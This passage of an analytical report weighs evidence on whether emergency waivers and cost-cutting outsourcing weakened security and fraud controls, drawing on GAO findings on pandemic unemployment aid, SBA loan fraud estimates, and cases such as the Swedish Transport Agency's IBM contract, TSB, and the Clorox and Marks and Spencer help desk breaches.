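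That is the best evidence here on the rate of damaging incidents, and it shows no clear change. It would not include data copied unnoticed or breaches discovered later. The survey's average cost for businesses that suffered such losses was £3,230 in one report and £8,460 in the next, but the government had changed how it collected costs in between and warned against comparing the two figures.

### The German damage estimate

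In *Cybersicherheit*, Engels (2021) of the Cologne Institute for Economic Research estimated that attacks on people working from home cost German companies €52.5 billion in 2020, €31 billion more than before the pandemic.

Insurance Journal reported that the calculations drew on a survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. For that survey, described in Bitkom's *German businesses under attack* (2021), interviewers questioned security managers and other executives at 1,067 companies. Bitkom estimated total losses from theft, espionage and sabotage at €223 billion a year, up from €103 billion in 2018–2019. Of the 817 companies that allowed home working, 59% reported security incidents that could be attributed to it, and half of those incidents caused damage.

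The link to home working therefore rests on executives' judgement. An executive whose company was attacked in 2020, when most of its office staff were at home, might well blame home working for an attack that would have happened anyway. Home working was also widely discussed at the time, so executives may have recalled it more easily than other causes.

Even if Engels's estimate is correct, home working accounts for only a modest part of the rise. Total losses went up by €120 billion, and the extra €31 billion that Engels attributes to home working is about a quarter of that. Without it, annual losses would still have reached €192 billion, nearly twice the earlier level. Engels's figures also imply that home working accounted for about 21% of all losses (€21.5 billion) before the pandemic and about 24% in 2020, a small change given how many more people were working from home.

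Bitkom named ransomware as the main driver, with losses from extortion and disrupted systems more than quadrupling. Losses were already rising before the pandemic. Bitkom's *Angriffsziel deutsche Wirtschaft* (2019) found that they had almost doubled from €55 billion a year in 2016–2017, counting physical and digital attacks together. They have not fallen back since, and Bitkom (2026) put this year's losses at between €211 billion and €270.8 billion. If the rushed arrangements of 2020 had caused most of the increase, losses should have eased as companies replaced those arrangements. Growth in organised crime fits the continued high losses better, although permanent home working could also account for some of them.

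Engels told reporters that companies had too often lacked work laptops, training and security plans. This is a reasonable account of how rushed home working could lead to harm, but the estimate does not separate companies that lacked these things from those that had them.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of rushed migration. To do that, a study would need to compare organisations that moved in a hurry with ones that were prepared, from before the pandemic until well after it. Suppose that 5% of the prepared organisations had a serious incident in 2019 and 8% in 2021, while the rushed ones went from 5% to 12%. Criminals attacked both groups more, so the rushed group's rate would probably have risen by three percentage points anyway. Hurry would probably explain the other four points, provided both groups were equally good at noticing incidents.

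The closest thing to a natural experiment on hurried moves to home working is a comparison of UK businesses and charities. If charities did have a gentler move, and hurry caused incidents, then reported breaches should have risen among businesses relative to charities. Instead, they fell relative to charities. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways and both had become worse at monitoring.

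Evidence about how intruders got in would also help. Aldasoro and colleagues mention that attackers compromised the VPN services that let staff of European Union institutions work from home. The attack involved technology that organisations were expanding, but the researchers do not say whether a skipped check let the attackers in.

Firm size complicates comparisons between firms that were prepared for home working, for example by having a VPN, and firms that weren't. In the 2021 UK survey, 83% of large businesses had a VPN, compared with 34% of all businesses, and 64% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 39% overall. A researcher who compared firms with and without a VPN, without accounting for size, could easily conclude that being prepared makes breaches more likely.

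## What happened when governments formally waived checks in the pandemic?

In the pandemic's aid programmes, lawmakers and regulators dropped checks openly, through laws and published policies, whereas many of the gaps found in the telework audits arose without anyone deciding to drop a check. Because the laws and policies are dated, we can see when a check was dropped, when it was restored and sometimes what it then detected.

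The largest case is Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which the CARES Act, the main US relief law, created on 27 March 2020. It paid weekly benefits to people who could not work because of Covid-19 and were not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed. The states ran it, and the federal Labor Department oversaw them.

### Paying claims on the applicant's word

According to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024), an ordinary unemployment claim goes through four steps. The worker applies, and state staff review the application and any attached documents. Staff may then question the worker and the former employer before the state approves the claim and sends the money.

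For the first nine months of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), self-certification replaced the two middle steps of the claims process. Applicants declared that their work history and circumstances qualified them, and the state approved the claim and paid. Claimants then certified each week that they still qualified. The process no longer had anyone read a claim before the state paid it.

The CARES Act required states to accept self-certification, and applicants did not have to prove their earlier income or self-employment. States could not have done part of the ordinary review anyway, because self-employed people have no employer to call.

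In one case that GAO examined, a claimant certified that Covid-19 had forced a lawn-care business to stop work in early February 2020, when the claimant's state had no reported cases and no restrictions. A clerk who read the form would probably have noticed that the date was too early. GAO found no sign that the state had tried to verify the claim during the 28 weeks it paid benefits, which totaled more than $4,000.

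States could also backdate claims automatically, which increased how much money a false claim could bring in. Someone who applied on 1 May and reported losing work on 1 April received money for April too. This helped people whose applications had sat in a queue, but it also meant a large first payment before anyone had verified much. One state paid out over $9,000 on a claim before rejecting it, about a month after it arrived, because the claimant had not completed an identity check.

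The other rule concerned the size of the weekly benefit. The Labor Department at first advised states to accept the applicant's word on this too, and only in July 2020 made clear that self-employed applicants needed proof of income to get more than the minimum. Most states had already been more careful. They paid everyone the minimum first and recalculated when documents arrived, which postponed the check but limited what the state could lose in the meantime.

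### How the checks came back

In spring 2023 GAO asked the states when they had used various antifraud checks in PUA, and 47 states and the District of Columbia answered. The table gives the share of those 48 that reported using each check.

| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-issued identity documents | 35.4% | 58.3% | 85.4% |
| Identity check by an outside company | 18.8% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
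| Data analytics, to spot unusual claims | 43.8% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Internet address the claim came from | 47.9% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Immigration status | 72.9% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| System for exchanging information on why a job ended | 41.7% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The April figures make the start look worse than it was, because states whose programmes had not yet opened had no checks to report. Most states had begun paying claims by the end of May, so June is a fairer starting point. About two in five states were still not verifying identity documents then. The last row hardly moved, which makes sense because it covers information that mostly comes from employers.

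The figures have other weaknesses. State officials were reporting in 2023 what they had done in 2020, and GAO did not verify their answers or establish whether a state ran a check on every claim or only on some.

In December 2020, Congress required new applicants to document their earlier work and states to have procedures for verifying identity as far as was reasonable and practicable. That month, 77% of the states were already verifying identity documents, up from 54% in May. The share rose only to 85% after the law passed, so most of the states that restored this check did so before Congress required it.

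Some states seem to have added checks because they saw fraud happening. One began using an identity service after a surge of suspicious claims in July 2020, and later looked for bank details or addresses that appeared on several claims. Another noticed that thieves were diverting the benefits of genuine claimants, and officials said extra identity checks helped end the surge. About one state in seven never reported verifying identity documents.

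A restored check also has to be effective. GAO found that one state had accepted a tax form printed in several fonts, with a Social Security number that was not the applicant's. In another case, an applicant passed an outside company's identity check, and only a request for proof of income and residence revealed that the person appeared to work in a different state. The applicant received over $13,000 before the state stopped paying.

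### Claims that states had already approved

Some states that introduced identity checks applied them only to new applicants. GAO describes a claim filed in July 2020, a month before the state began verifying identities. The claim had several signs of fraud: an unusually high number of claims came from the same single-family house, the Social Security number had no connection with the state, and the claimant had a record of steady income in another state some distance away. The state never ran its new check on this claimant and paid over $13,000 across 65 weeks.

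Every payment on a benefit claim depends on the first approval. If nobody revisits that approval, a claimant approved during the weeks without checks can keep collecting after the checks return. The new check will still look effective because fraud among new applicants falls. According to GAO, states should apply new controls to continuing claims as well. Weekly certification did not serve this purpose because claimants only had to repeat their own statements.

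During the pandemic, the Defense Department relaxed its 35-day limit on inactive accounts and kept them open. Restoring the limit protects the department only if administrators also close the accounts that exceeded it in the meantime.

### How much fraud, and how much of it came from the waiver?

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud across all unemployment insurance during the pandemic totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion, or about 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. GAO sampled payments, matched them against other federal databases and used statistical methods to estimate the total. It closely reviewed 260 Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) payments. One payment in the wider sample shared an email address with more than 2,000 others.

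The Labor Department objected to the method and said the estimate was probably too high. GAO replied that its range already accounted for the sample size, and that it had used several data sources because signs of fraud can be misleading.

By May 2023, states had reported $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds, including $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, which is far below GAO's range. The fraud figure is better read as a minimum, because a state has to investigate and hear the claimant before it declares an overpayment, and states had moved their unemployment staff to helping applicants during the surge. The Labor Department may still be right that GAO's range is too high, but the range would have to be about twenty times too high for the states' figure to be correct.

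For PUA alone, the Labor Department estimated that 17% of the money was overpaid, nearly $22 billion out of $131 billion, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Overpayments include honest mistakes. The department's rate of improper payments was about twice as high, at 35.9%, according to *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Federal agencies count a payment as improper if it was too large or too small, or if they lack the evidence to tell. Self-certification probably added to the payments in that last group, because a state that never asked for documents has little to review afterwards. Dropping a check can therefore make harm harder to measure as well as more likely.

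Key & Associates (2023), an accounting firm that audited PUA for the Labor Department's inspector general, found signs of possible fraud in 10.8% of claims, including Social Security numbers that had been used to claim in several states or that belonged to dead people. The firm attributed the overpayments to self-certification, a tenfold rise in claims that overwhelmed state systems, and states' difficulties in setting up new programmes.

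GAO found a higher fraud rate in PUA than in the other unemployment programmes, which suggests that the waiver caused some of the fraud. Ordinary unemployment insurance is a rough comparison group, and a better one than any available for remote work. It ran in the same states during the same months and faced the same criminals and the same surge in claims, but its staff could still review a claim and contact the employer.

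The comparison is imperfect, though, because PUA covered people whose work is harder to verify. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a body of federal inspectors general, found that states had limited means of confirming a gig worker's income even when they received documents. Some fraud would have got through even if the programme had required proof from the first day.

Other weaknesses predated the pandemic. In 2015 the Labor Department's inspector general had recommended that states check for multiple claims from one internet address and for claims from abroad. The department said it had taken steps, but the recommendations were still open in July 2024. So a state that did not make these checks in April 2020 may never have made them.

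### The business loans

The Small Business Administration (SBA) put about $1.2 trillion into two pandemic loan programmes. In the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), private lenders made the loans and the government guaranteed them. The SBA made the Economic Injury Disaster Loans (EIDL) itself.

The SBA's inspector general (SBA OIG) concluded in June 2023 that the agency had weakened or removed controls in its rush to pay, and estimated that more than $200 billion, about 17% of the money, had gone out in potentially fraudulent loans. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) divides this into $136 billion in EIDL loans and $64 billion in PPP loans.

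The SBA responded in 2023 that its inspector general had greatly overestimated the fraud. It put the likely figure at about $36 billion, which is 3% of the money lent, and said most of the fraud dated from 2020, before the agency tightened its checks. The two estimates seem to measure different things. SBA OIG used past investigations and data analysis to identify loans that resembled known schemes, and said they deserved investigation. The SBA estimated how many were likely to prove fraudulent.

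At least one check would have taken very little time. For PRAC's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025), analysts drew a random sample of 662,000 identity records from the two loan programmes and pandemic unemployment insurance. They asked the Social Security Administration whether each Social Security number was valid and matched the name and, where available, the date of birth. It answered in less than a week. In 23,854 cases, nearly 4% of the sample, the details did not fully match. From this, PRAC estimated that about $79 billion had gone to applicants using stolen or invalid numbers, $55.8 billion of it in EIDL loans.

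Some of those mismatches are innocent, such as a nickname or a first and last name in the wrong order. The $79 billion also overlaps with the other estimates, so it can't be added to them. The exercise does show that time pressure is a poor excuse for skipping this check. The slow part is negotiating the legal agreement that agencies need before they can share the data, which PRAC says can take a long time. If an agency has no agreement when the emergency starts, it can't make even a one-week check.

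A related problem was that the PPP application form did not require a date of birth, and PRAC could obtain one for only about 13% of applicants. An agency can postpone a check until after payment, but only if the form collects the information required for the check.

Private lenders sometimes had a financial motive to skip steps. The Justice Department alleged that one PPP lender, now bankrupt, had removed steps from its standard review of borrowers to process more applications and earn more fees. The lender settled in 2024.

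Reviewing the loans has been slow. Five years after the programmes began, SBA OIG (2025) reported that matching its records with the Labor Department's had turned up about $2.3 billion in potentially fraudulent EIDL loans, including nearly $1.4 billion it had not previously known about.

SBA OIG made 77 recommendations about the pandemic programmes between March 2020 and June 2023, and 39 were still open at the end of June 2023. By 31 December 2024 the SBA had closed 24 of the 39, according to SBA OIG's *COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape Recommendations Update* (2025). SBA OIG closed four more in early 2025, including a recommendation that the SBA review funded applications from foreign internet addresses.

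Six of the 15 recommendations that remained at the end of 2024 concerned the security of the systems behind the disaster loans. In three of them, SBA OIG wanted the agency to review its list of unrepaired weaknesses every quarter, track changes to its systems automatically and keep their security approvals up to date. On these, the SBA said it was buying a new tool and would then train staff to use it. On others, it said it was drafting new procedures. It had rejected none of the six but had repeatedly needed more time.

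Two further recommendations were in dispute. SBA OIG wanted the agency to recover $100,000 that a grant recipient had spent before its award began, and the SBA said it could not. The deputy inspector general wrote in the introduction to SBA OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the SBA in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) that the weaknesses the pandemic exposed still existed.

### The claims portals

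Some states took PUA claims through their existing systems for ordinary unemployment insurance, which had some antifraud checks but also old faults. Others hired contractors to build new systems. Ohio, Colorado and Illinois hired the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three opened new portals within about two months of the CARES Act.

In mid-May 2020 all three states learned that some claimants could see other people's information, including Social Security numbers. Deloitte said about three dozen claimants had been able to open a restricted page while logged in to their state's site (Haslett, 2020, *Struggle of unemployment claimants compounded by data breach*). It said it had cut off access within an hour of learning of the problem. In Colorado the page had by then been open for almost two weeks.

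The data of tens of thousands of claimants was exposed, but only a few users were known to have been able to see it. Colorado identified six users who had gained access, and offered credit monitoring to all 72,000 claimants in its system. The Illinois Department of Employment Security (2020) told state legislators that it would notify 32,483 claimants because of a single user, who had reported the fault immediately. In *IDES Notifying Claimants Whose Information May Have Been Viewed* (2020), the department said it believed this user had unintentionally viewed the details of a handful of others.

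Reports disagree on how many users were involved in Ohio's PUA data leak. Haslett gives the state's figure of 12, while Barth, in *Colorado, Florida & Ohio become latest states to disclose PUA program data leaks*, gives roughly two dozen. Barth's number fits Deloitte's total of three dozen better, since Illinois and Colorado together account for only seven.

Illinois notified so many people partly because its logging was poor. The logs showed who had accessed other people's records but not whose records they were, so the department had to write to everyone whose data might have been exposed. With fuller logs, it might have sent only a few letters.

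None of the three states found evidence that anyone had misused the data. The fault was a simple failure of access control, and a tester who logged in as an ordinary claimant and tried to reach restricted pages would probably have found it. It is less certain that haste was to blame. Security experts told Barth's publication, SC Media, that hasty construction was the likely cause, but they were making an informed guess. Florida and Arkansas also exposed claimants' data, which suggests a problem wider than one contractor's mistake. But Deloitte built PUA portals for other states in the same rush and said none of those had leaked.

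### Two health waivers

On 16 March 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell Covid-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, before it had reviewed them. Companies had to validate their tests, notify the FDA and disclose that the agency had not reviewed them. Well over a hundred tests reached the market, and some were inaccurate.

Accuracy matters greatly for this kind of test. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the disease, and that the test detects 90% of past infections and correctly gives a negative result to 95% of people who were never infected. It will find 45 of the 50 past infections but also give about 48 false positives, so about half the positive results will be wrong. If only 85% of the uninfected correctly test negative, false positives rise to about 143, and about three in four positive results will be wrong. Someone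 who trusts a false positive may take risks because they believe they are immune.

The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May, seven weeks after it began. Companies now had to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data within ten business days. This also applied to tests already on sale, whereas some states failed to apply restored checks to unemployment claims they had already let through. FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed.

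The other waiver lasted much longer. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a doctor who sees patients by video normally needs a contract in which the video company promises to protect patients' information. On 17 March 2020 the health department's Office for Civil Rights announced that it would not penalise providers who, in good faith, used ordinary video apps such as FaceTime or Skype without such a contract. The exemption did not cover services that broadcast to the public. It ended with the public health emergency on 11 May 2023, and the office gave providers another 90 days, until 9 August, to comply.

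That ending was orderly, with a published date and time to prepare. It is much harder to say whether patients were harmed in the three years before it. The missing contract normally obliges the video company to tell the doctor about a leak, so a low number of reported leaks would prove little. A laboratory can show that an antibody test is bad, but a patient may never find out that a consultation has leaked, which may be part of the reason the antibody test waiver ended in weeks and the video waiver lasted years.

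### What speed gained

Labor Department officials said that setting up a new government benefit programme normally takes 30 to 48 months, even when done quickly. Most states were paying Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claims within about two months. Thirty months from the CARES Act would have been September 2022, a year after PUA ended, so without a hurried launch the programme as a whole would have come too late for the people it was meant to help.

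Key & Associates concluded that these people did receive the benefits Congress intended, more than $130 billion, compared with about $153 billion from ordinary unemployment insurance over the same period. GAO put the average PUA payment at $232 a week. The US Census Bureau estimated that unemployment insurance of all kinds kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020. That estimate doesn't measure the value of paying quickly, but people who have lost their income need money soon. Haslett interviewed a part-time waitress in Ohio who was laid off on 16 March. Even with the checks waived, she received her first payment about two months later, and the next day she learned that her data had been exposed.

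A government can also undo more of the harm from delay than from fraud. A state can pay an honest claimant for the weeks it was late, although back pay doesn't undo an eviction. It seldom recovers stolen money. By May 2023 the states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1% of the low end of GAO's estimate. By the end of 2024 prosecutors had won convictions or guilty pleas against 2,532 defendants across all the relief programmes, but they have recovered only a small share of the losses.

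Speed is therefore a better justification for some of the waivers than for others. Asking a self-employed cleaner for proof of last year's income, and having a clerk read it, could have held up millions of payments. Matching a Social Security number against a government database is a much smaller task. Seventeen of the 48 states in GAO's survey reported verifying identity documents as early as April 2020, so it was at least possible to do that check in a hurry. Comparing how quickly those states and the others paid their first claims would directly measure how much the check delayed payment.

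## Does giving outsiders control of IT to save money weaken access control?

An organisation that outsources its IT to save money usually has time to plan, unlike a state that must start paying millions of claims within weeks. But outsourcing changes who makes everyday decisions about access. When a company runs its own IT, a few employees it has vetted hold the administrator accounts, its help desk resets forgotten passwords, and its staff read the logs. After outsourcing, the supplier's technicians hold those accounts, and some may work for a subcontractor in another country. The supplier decides whom to hire, its help desk takes calls from people who say they are locked out, and it may also keep the logs, including records of its own technicians' actions.

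The customer can still write vetting into the contract, limit each technician to the systems they maintain, and ask to see the logs. But it needs staff who know the systems well enough to do this, and they are often the people whose salaries the contract was meant to save. In 2019, CISA found badly configured Office 365 accounts at organisations that had used outside firms to move their email, and most of these organisations had no security team for the cloud. However, a specialist supplier may be much better at security than a small IT department that can't fill its posts.

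### Do organisations that outsource have more breaches?

*The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) tracked two kinds of security tool in US hospitals over time. Hospitals that invested in network controls, such as antivirus software and intrusion detection, had fewer breaches by outsiders. Those that invested in identity and access management, such as biometric scanning and user authentication, had fewer breaches by insiders but more by outsiders. One possible reason is that outsiders target central identity systems, which control access to everything else.

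These effects depended on how deeply a hospital was embedded in a network of IT outsourcing relationships. In more embedded hospitals, network controls did less to reduce breaches by outsiders. For example, if antivirus software cut outside breaches from ten to six per thousand hospitals with few outsourcing ties, it might cut them only from ten to eight among hospitals with many. Identity systems performed better in the more embedded hospitals, where they were associated with a smaller increase in outside breaches and did more to reduce insider breaches.

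So outsourcing ties made a hospital's own tools work better in some respects and worse in others. This doesn't show whether a hospital with more ties has more breaches in total, and being embedded in a network is not the same as having outsourced to save money. Breaches were also rare, with only about 8% of the observations coming from hospitals that had one at any point in the study.

A second study gives a less clear answer than it first seems to. Rice University's business school summarises it under the title *The Data Security Paradox* and warns that outsourcing security can make company data more vulnerable. But the surprising result in the study itself, Sen and Borle's *Estimating the Contextual Risk of Data Breach* (2015), concerned spending. The risk of a breach was higher where organisations invested more in IT security, both within states and within industries. Sen and Borle suggested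 that the money was going on the wrong kinds of control.

The Rice Business summary mentions outsourcing to help explain why laws forcing companies to disclose breaches did not always benefit consumers. It says companies may respond by hiring outside protection services, and some security software has weaknesses of its own. It gives no figures comparing companies that outsourced their security with companies that didn't. The spending result may instead reflect that industries under heavy attack buy more security. Sen and Borle found a relationship in the same direction whether they used current or earlier investment, but that doesn't rule this out, since an industry that criminals target one year will probably still be a target the next. The study is therefore weak evidence about outsourcing in either direction.

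Evidence from the US government suggests the opposite. *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) compared the number of security incidents that the 24 largest federal departments and agencies reported from 2012 to 2015 with how they spent their IT budgets. Agencies that spent a larger share on cloud computing reported fewer incidents, and so did agencies that spent more on new systems than on maintaining old ones. In the revised version, *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks*, each extra percentage point of the budget spent on modernisation was associated with 5.6% fewer incidents.

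Their explanation is that a cloud company can pay for better security staff than a federal agency with rigid salary scales, and that when it finds a weakness in one customer's system, it can fix the same weakness for every customer. They also expected that moving a system off an agency's premises would make it easier to control who gets in, and so reduce the harm insiders can do.

This study also has limits. It has only 96 observations, and one agency spent nearly its whole IT budget on the cloud in one year, compared with an average of about 6%. About 30% of the incidents involved paper documents rather than computers. Moving an old system to the cloud also usually means rebuilding it to meet the supplier's standards, so some of the benefit may come from the new system rather than the new owner. The agencies that spent heavily on the cloud were not necessarily trying to save money.

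Each agency's inspector general scores its security management, including whether it closes accounts that people no longer need and how it oversees contractors' systems. Pang and Tanriverdi found that old systems added less risk at agencies with high scores. An agency that outsources needs that kind of management just as much, though the study doesn't test whether high scores also made cloud contracts safer.

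The number of suppliers may also matter. Chu and Cavusoglu (2025), in *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, found that organisations that bought the parts of their main business software from fewer vendors had fewer breaches, by both insiders and outsiders. They argued that compatible parts are easier to manage. A cost-cutting deal could reduce the number of vendors by combining work into one big contract, or increase the number of companies with access if the main supplier uses many subcontractors.

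Overall, these studies don't support a general rule that outsourcing weakens security. But none of them isolates contracts signed to save money, and an average can hide deals that went badly. Examining those deals requires looking at individual cases.

### The Swedish Transport Agency

The Swedish Transport Agency (Transportstyrelsen) keeps the country's register of vehicles and drivers. It also issues driving licences to undercover police and intelligence officers in their false names, which the law calls protected identities. Until 2015 another public body, the Transport Administration (Trafikverket), ran its computers. The government inquiry report *Granskning av Transportstyrelsens upphandling av it-drift* (Bull, Kristiansson and colleagues, 2018) describes how IBM took over this work.

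Saving money was one of the main aims of the outsourcing. In 2012 and 2013 the agency drew up a plan to cut its costs, and managers thought the Transport Administration was charging more than the market price. The agency signed a contract with IBM in April 2015, with IBM due to take over that September. The agency was also running two other big IT procurements at the time. IBM's model relied on subcontractors abroad, including in the Czech Republic. According to the agency's information security officer, people on the project knew the agency could not insist on Swedish staff, because this would wreck the delivery model and prevent the savings.

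Swedish law required the agency to vet people before they took part in work that mattered to national security. The agency also needed a security agreement with each supplier and subcontractor. Only one employee, the head of protective security, could do the vetting and agreements, and by May 2015 they were already late.

A memo that month gave the director-general, Maria Ågren, two options. The agency could finish the security work first, which would take an estimated one to two months. Or it could issue a waiver and carry on with confidentiality undertakings and a short training course as substitutes, at the risk of breaking three laws. Ågren signed the waiver. The board had heard shortly before the memo that each month of delay would cost about 10 million kronor, so by the agency's figures, finishing the security work first would have cost 10 to 20 million.

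Several security staff told the inquiry that they wrote the memo to show that such a waiver was impossible, and that they were surprised when Ågren signed it. Others involved contradicted them. Ågren said she had understood the waivers to be permitted exemptions that would last until the vetting was finished.

She approved a second waiver by telephone in July, while she was on holiday. According to *Dom nr 15/19* (2019), a judgment of Sweden's labour court (Arbetsdomstolen), the agency gave two storage technicians in the Czech Republic access to its systems on 18 August 2015. Nobody had vetted them as the law required, and the agency knew very little about them. IBM did not finish its security assessments of them until late November. An official in the approval chain testified that he let the access requests through because of an order he traced directly to the waiver.

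Most cases lack evidence like this testimony. The court concluded that the second waiver broke the protective security law and led to the technicians' access. It also noted that the law does not let the head of an agency grant exemptions. Proper vetting might have taken far longer than two months, because Sweden's police registers contain little about people who have always lived elsewhere. Ågren said she learned this only when she met the security police in February 2016. The agency began cutting back the technicians' access the next month.

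However, access control was already poor before IBM arrived. Bull and colleagues found that the agency had long given out very broad permissions, partly because its systems were complicated and partly for efficiency. It had classified only some of its information by sensitivity, and only a handful of its roughly 100 applications had a manual explaining how to run them. The second waiver acknowledged that the agency had neglected security and stated that it was aiming higher now that a commercial company was taking over. In a sense, outsourcing exposed a check that the agency had never done well and forced it to decide openly whether to do it.

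Bull and colleagues similarly argued that the realistic alternative to the waivers was the agency doing the same things without writing them down. The waivers prompted the security police to investigate, so an agency with worse records might have avoided investigation for longer.

It is less clear whether anyone misused the access. In its *Statement about the information in media regarding our IT public procurement*, the agency wrote that it had no indication of data being spread improperly and that all equipment and data had stayed in Sweden. The Local, an English-language news site, reported that the IBM administrators in the Czech Republic had full access to all data and logs, citing the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, which had seen the security police's files. If that is right, logs showing no misuse would be less reassuring, because the administrators they were supposed to monitor had access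 to them.

Ågren lost her post in January 2017 and accepted a fine that June for carelessness with secret information. In September the state's disciplinary board dismissed her from the new post the government had given her. In 2019 the Swedish Labour Court (Arbetsdomstolen) found that the state had not proved she disclosed any secret information and ruled the dismissal unjustified, though it criticised her conduct.

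ITPro's *Sweden leaked confidential data to IBM in outsourcing deal* reported when the story broke that IBM had declined to comment and was not thought to be at fault. The agency's manager for the contract told the inquiry that IBM had been surprised by the security requirements when they finally appeared. IBM had some reason to be surprised, because the tender documents had left out the central questions about protective security. It agreed to have all its staff vetted at no extra charge, as long as it could keep its foreign delivery model.

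The agency eventually renegotiated the contract so that only vetted staff in Sweden would do the work. The finance director estimated the extra cost at about 190 million kronor over five years, roughly ten times the cost of the delay that the first waiver was meant to avoid. He said the new arrangement was still cheaper than the old one, but the inquiry could not check his figures.

Bull and colleagues thought the savings plan had probably harmed the agency's decisions, and pointed to the three parallel procurements, the tight timetable and the choice of a global supplier. Their main explanation for the lapse was that the agency did not know what sensitive information it had. The agency also seems to have been partly responsible for the tight deadline. Many people there were convinced that the Transport Administration could not keep running the systems beyond the end of 2015, but the inquiry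 found no sign that anyone had checked. The savings plan therefore seems to have been one cause of the lapse, at an agency that was already weak.

### TSB

Unlike in the Swedish case, the British bank TSB's supplier was a sister company. TSB had been renting its IT from Lloyds, its former owner. After buying TSB in 2015, the Spanish bank Sabadell planned to move it to a new platform that Sabadell's own IT company, SABIS, would build and run. Leaving Lloyds was expected to save a lot of money.

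The move took place over a weekend in April 2018. The customers' data arrived safely, but the platform failed. Customers could not get into their accounts, and some reported seeing other people's. TSB did not return to normal until December. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board commissioned to review the failure, concluded in 2019 that the platform had not been ready and that the board had not asked enough questions about a compressed timetable. Testers had load-tested only one of the two data centres.

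In December 2022 the UK's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. They found that it had managed the risks of outsourcing badly. For example, much of the written assurance that SABIS gave before the launch described what SABIS and its subcontractors expected to be true, rather than what they had confirmed, and TSB did not press them on it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over his oversight of the supplier.

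The problems with TSB's new platform came mainly from poor testing and supervision, and only slightly from weak access control. Saving money was one reason TSB changed platform, but it doesn't explain why the bank launched one that was not ready. The regulators and the reviewers blamed the planning and the haste.

### Help desks at Clorox and Marks and Spencer

A help desk agent who resets a password decides who gets access, and one who also resets the second proof of identity can undo multi-factor authentication in a single call. Outsourced help desks are attractive targets because the agent has probably never met the employee who is supposedly calling, and the supplier usually wants calls to be short.

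Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household goods, alleges that criminals got into its network in August 2023 through its outsourced help desk. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the IT services company that ran the help desk, for $380 million in a California court. According to the complaint, a caller pretended to be a Clorox employee and asked for a new password, and agents provided it without checking the caller's identity, then reset the caller's multi-factor authentication. Clorox also alleges that its procedures required agents to verify callers before a reset.

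Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it was not responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed Clorox's own defences for the damage. The two companies could both be partly right, since a help desk can let an intruder in by mistake and a well-defended network can still limit how far the intruder goes. That is a good reason to apply least privilege inside the network as well as at the login page.

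The complaint gives only Clorox's account and, even if accurate, doesn't show that cost-cutting caused the lapse. Cognizant had run the help desk for about ten years, and the check Clorox describes would have taken an agent a minute or two. Pressure to handle calls cheaply may have encouraged agents to skip it, but Clorox describes the failure as a breach of agreed rules.

The British retailer Marks and Spencer had a similar attack in April 2025. It stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated its lost profit at about £300 million. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. The company used Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, for its help desk. TCS said that none of its systems or users had been compromised. When Marks and Spencer moved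 the help desk contract to another supplier later that year, both companies said the tender had started in January, before the attack.

The public evidence is thinner than in the Clorox case, since Norman did not say which check failed or name the third party. In 2018, seven years before the attack, Marks and Spencer expanded its work with TCS as part of a programme that it expected to save about £30 million a year. The companies' disclosures show that this cost-cutting came before the breach, but not that it contributed to it.

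### Outsiders in federal payment and records systems

In 2025 the US government, wanting to cut costs, gave outsiders access to its systems. On 20 January President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk led in practice, and told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. Many of its members came from technology companies, and agencies hired some of them so that they could work inside.

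At the Treasury, they entered the bureau that makes most federal payments. Officials there told a federal court in New York that the bureau had meant to let one of the newcomers, a 25-year-old engineer, only read its payment systems, but had mistakenly and briefly given him the power to change data in one system. The officials found no sign that he had used it. He had also emailed a spreadsheet containing personal information to people at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval, which broke the bureau's rules.

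In February Judge Jeannette Vargas blocked the team's access, finding that the Treasury had rushed the arrangement without properly weighing the risks. She did not hold that such access was unlawful in principle, and over the following months she let named members back in once the Treasury showed that they had completed training and vetting. This is an unusually clear case of postponed checks, because the same people could do the same job after ordinary steps that took weeks.

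The Social Security Administration gave a similar team access to records on nearly everyone with a Social Security number. Ellen Hollander, a judge in Maryland, restricted that access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued. The administration argued that the team members were agency staff who needed the data to find fraud and waste and to modernise old systems, and that judges should not decide which employees an agency may trust with its records. In January 2026, however, the government corrected its earlier statements to the Maryland court, reporting that team members had shared agency data through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved for that purpose.

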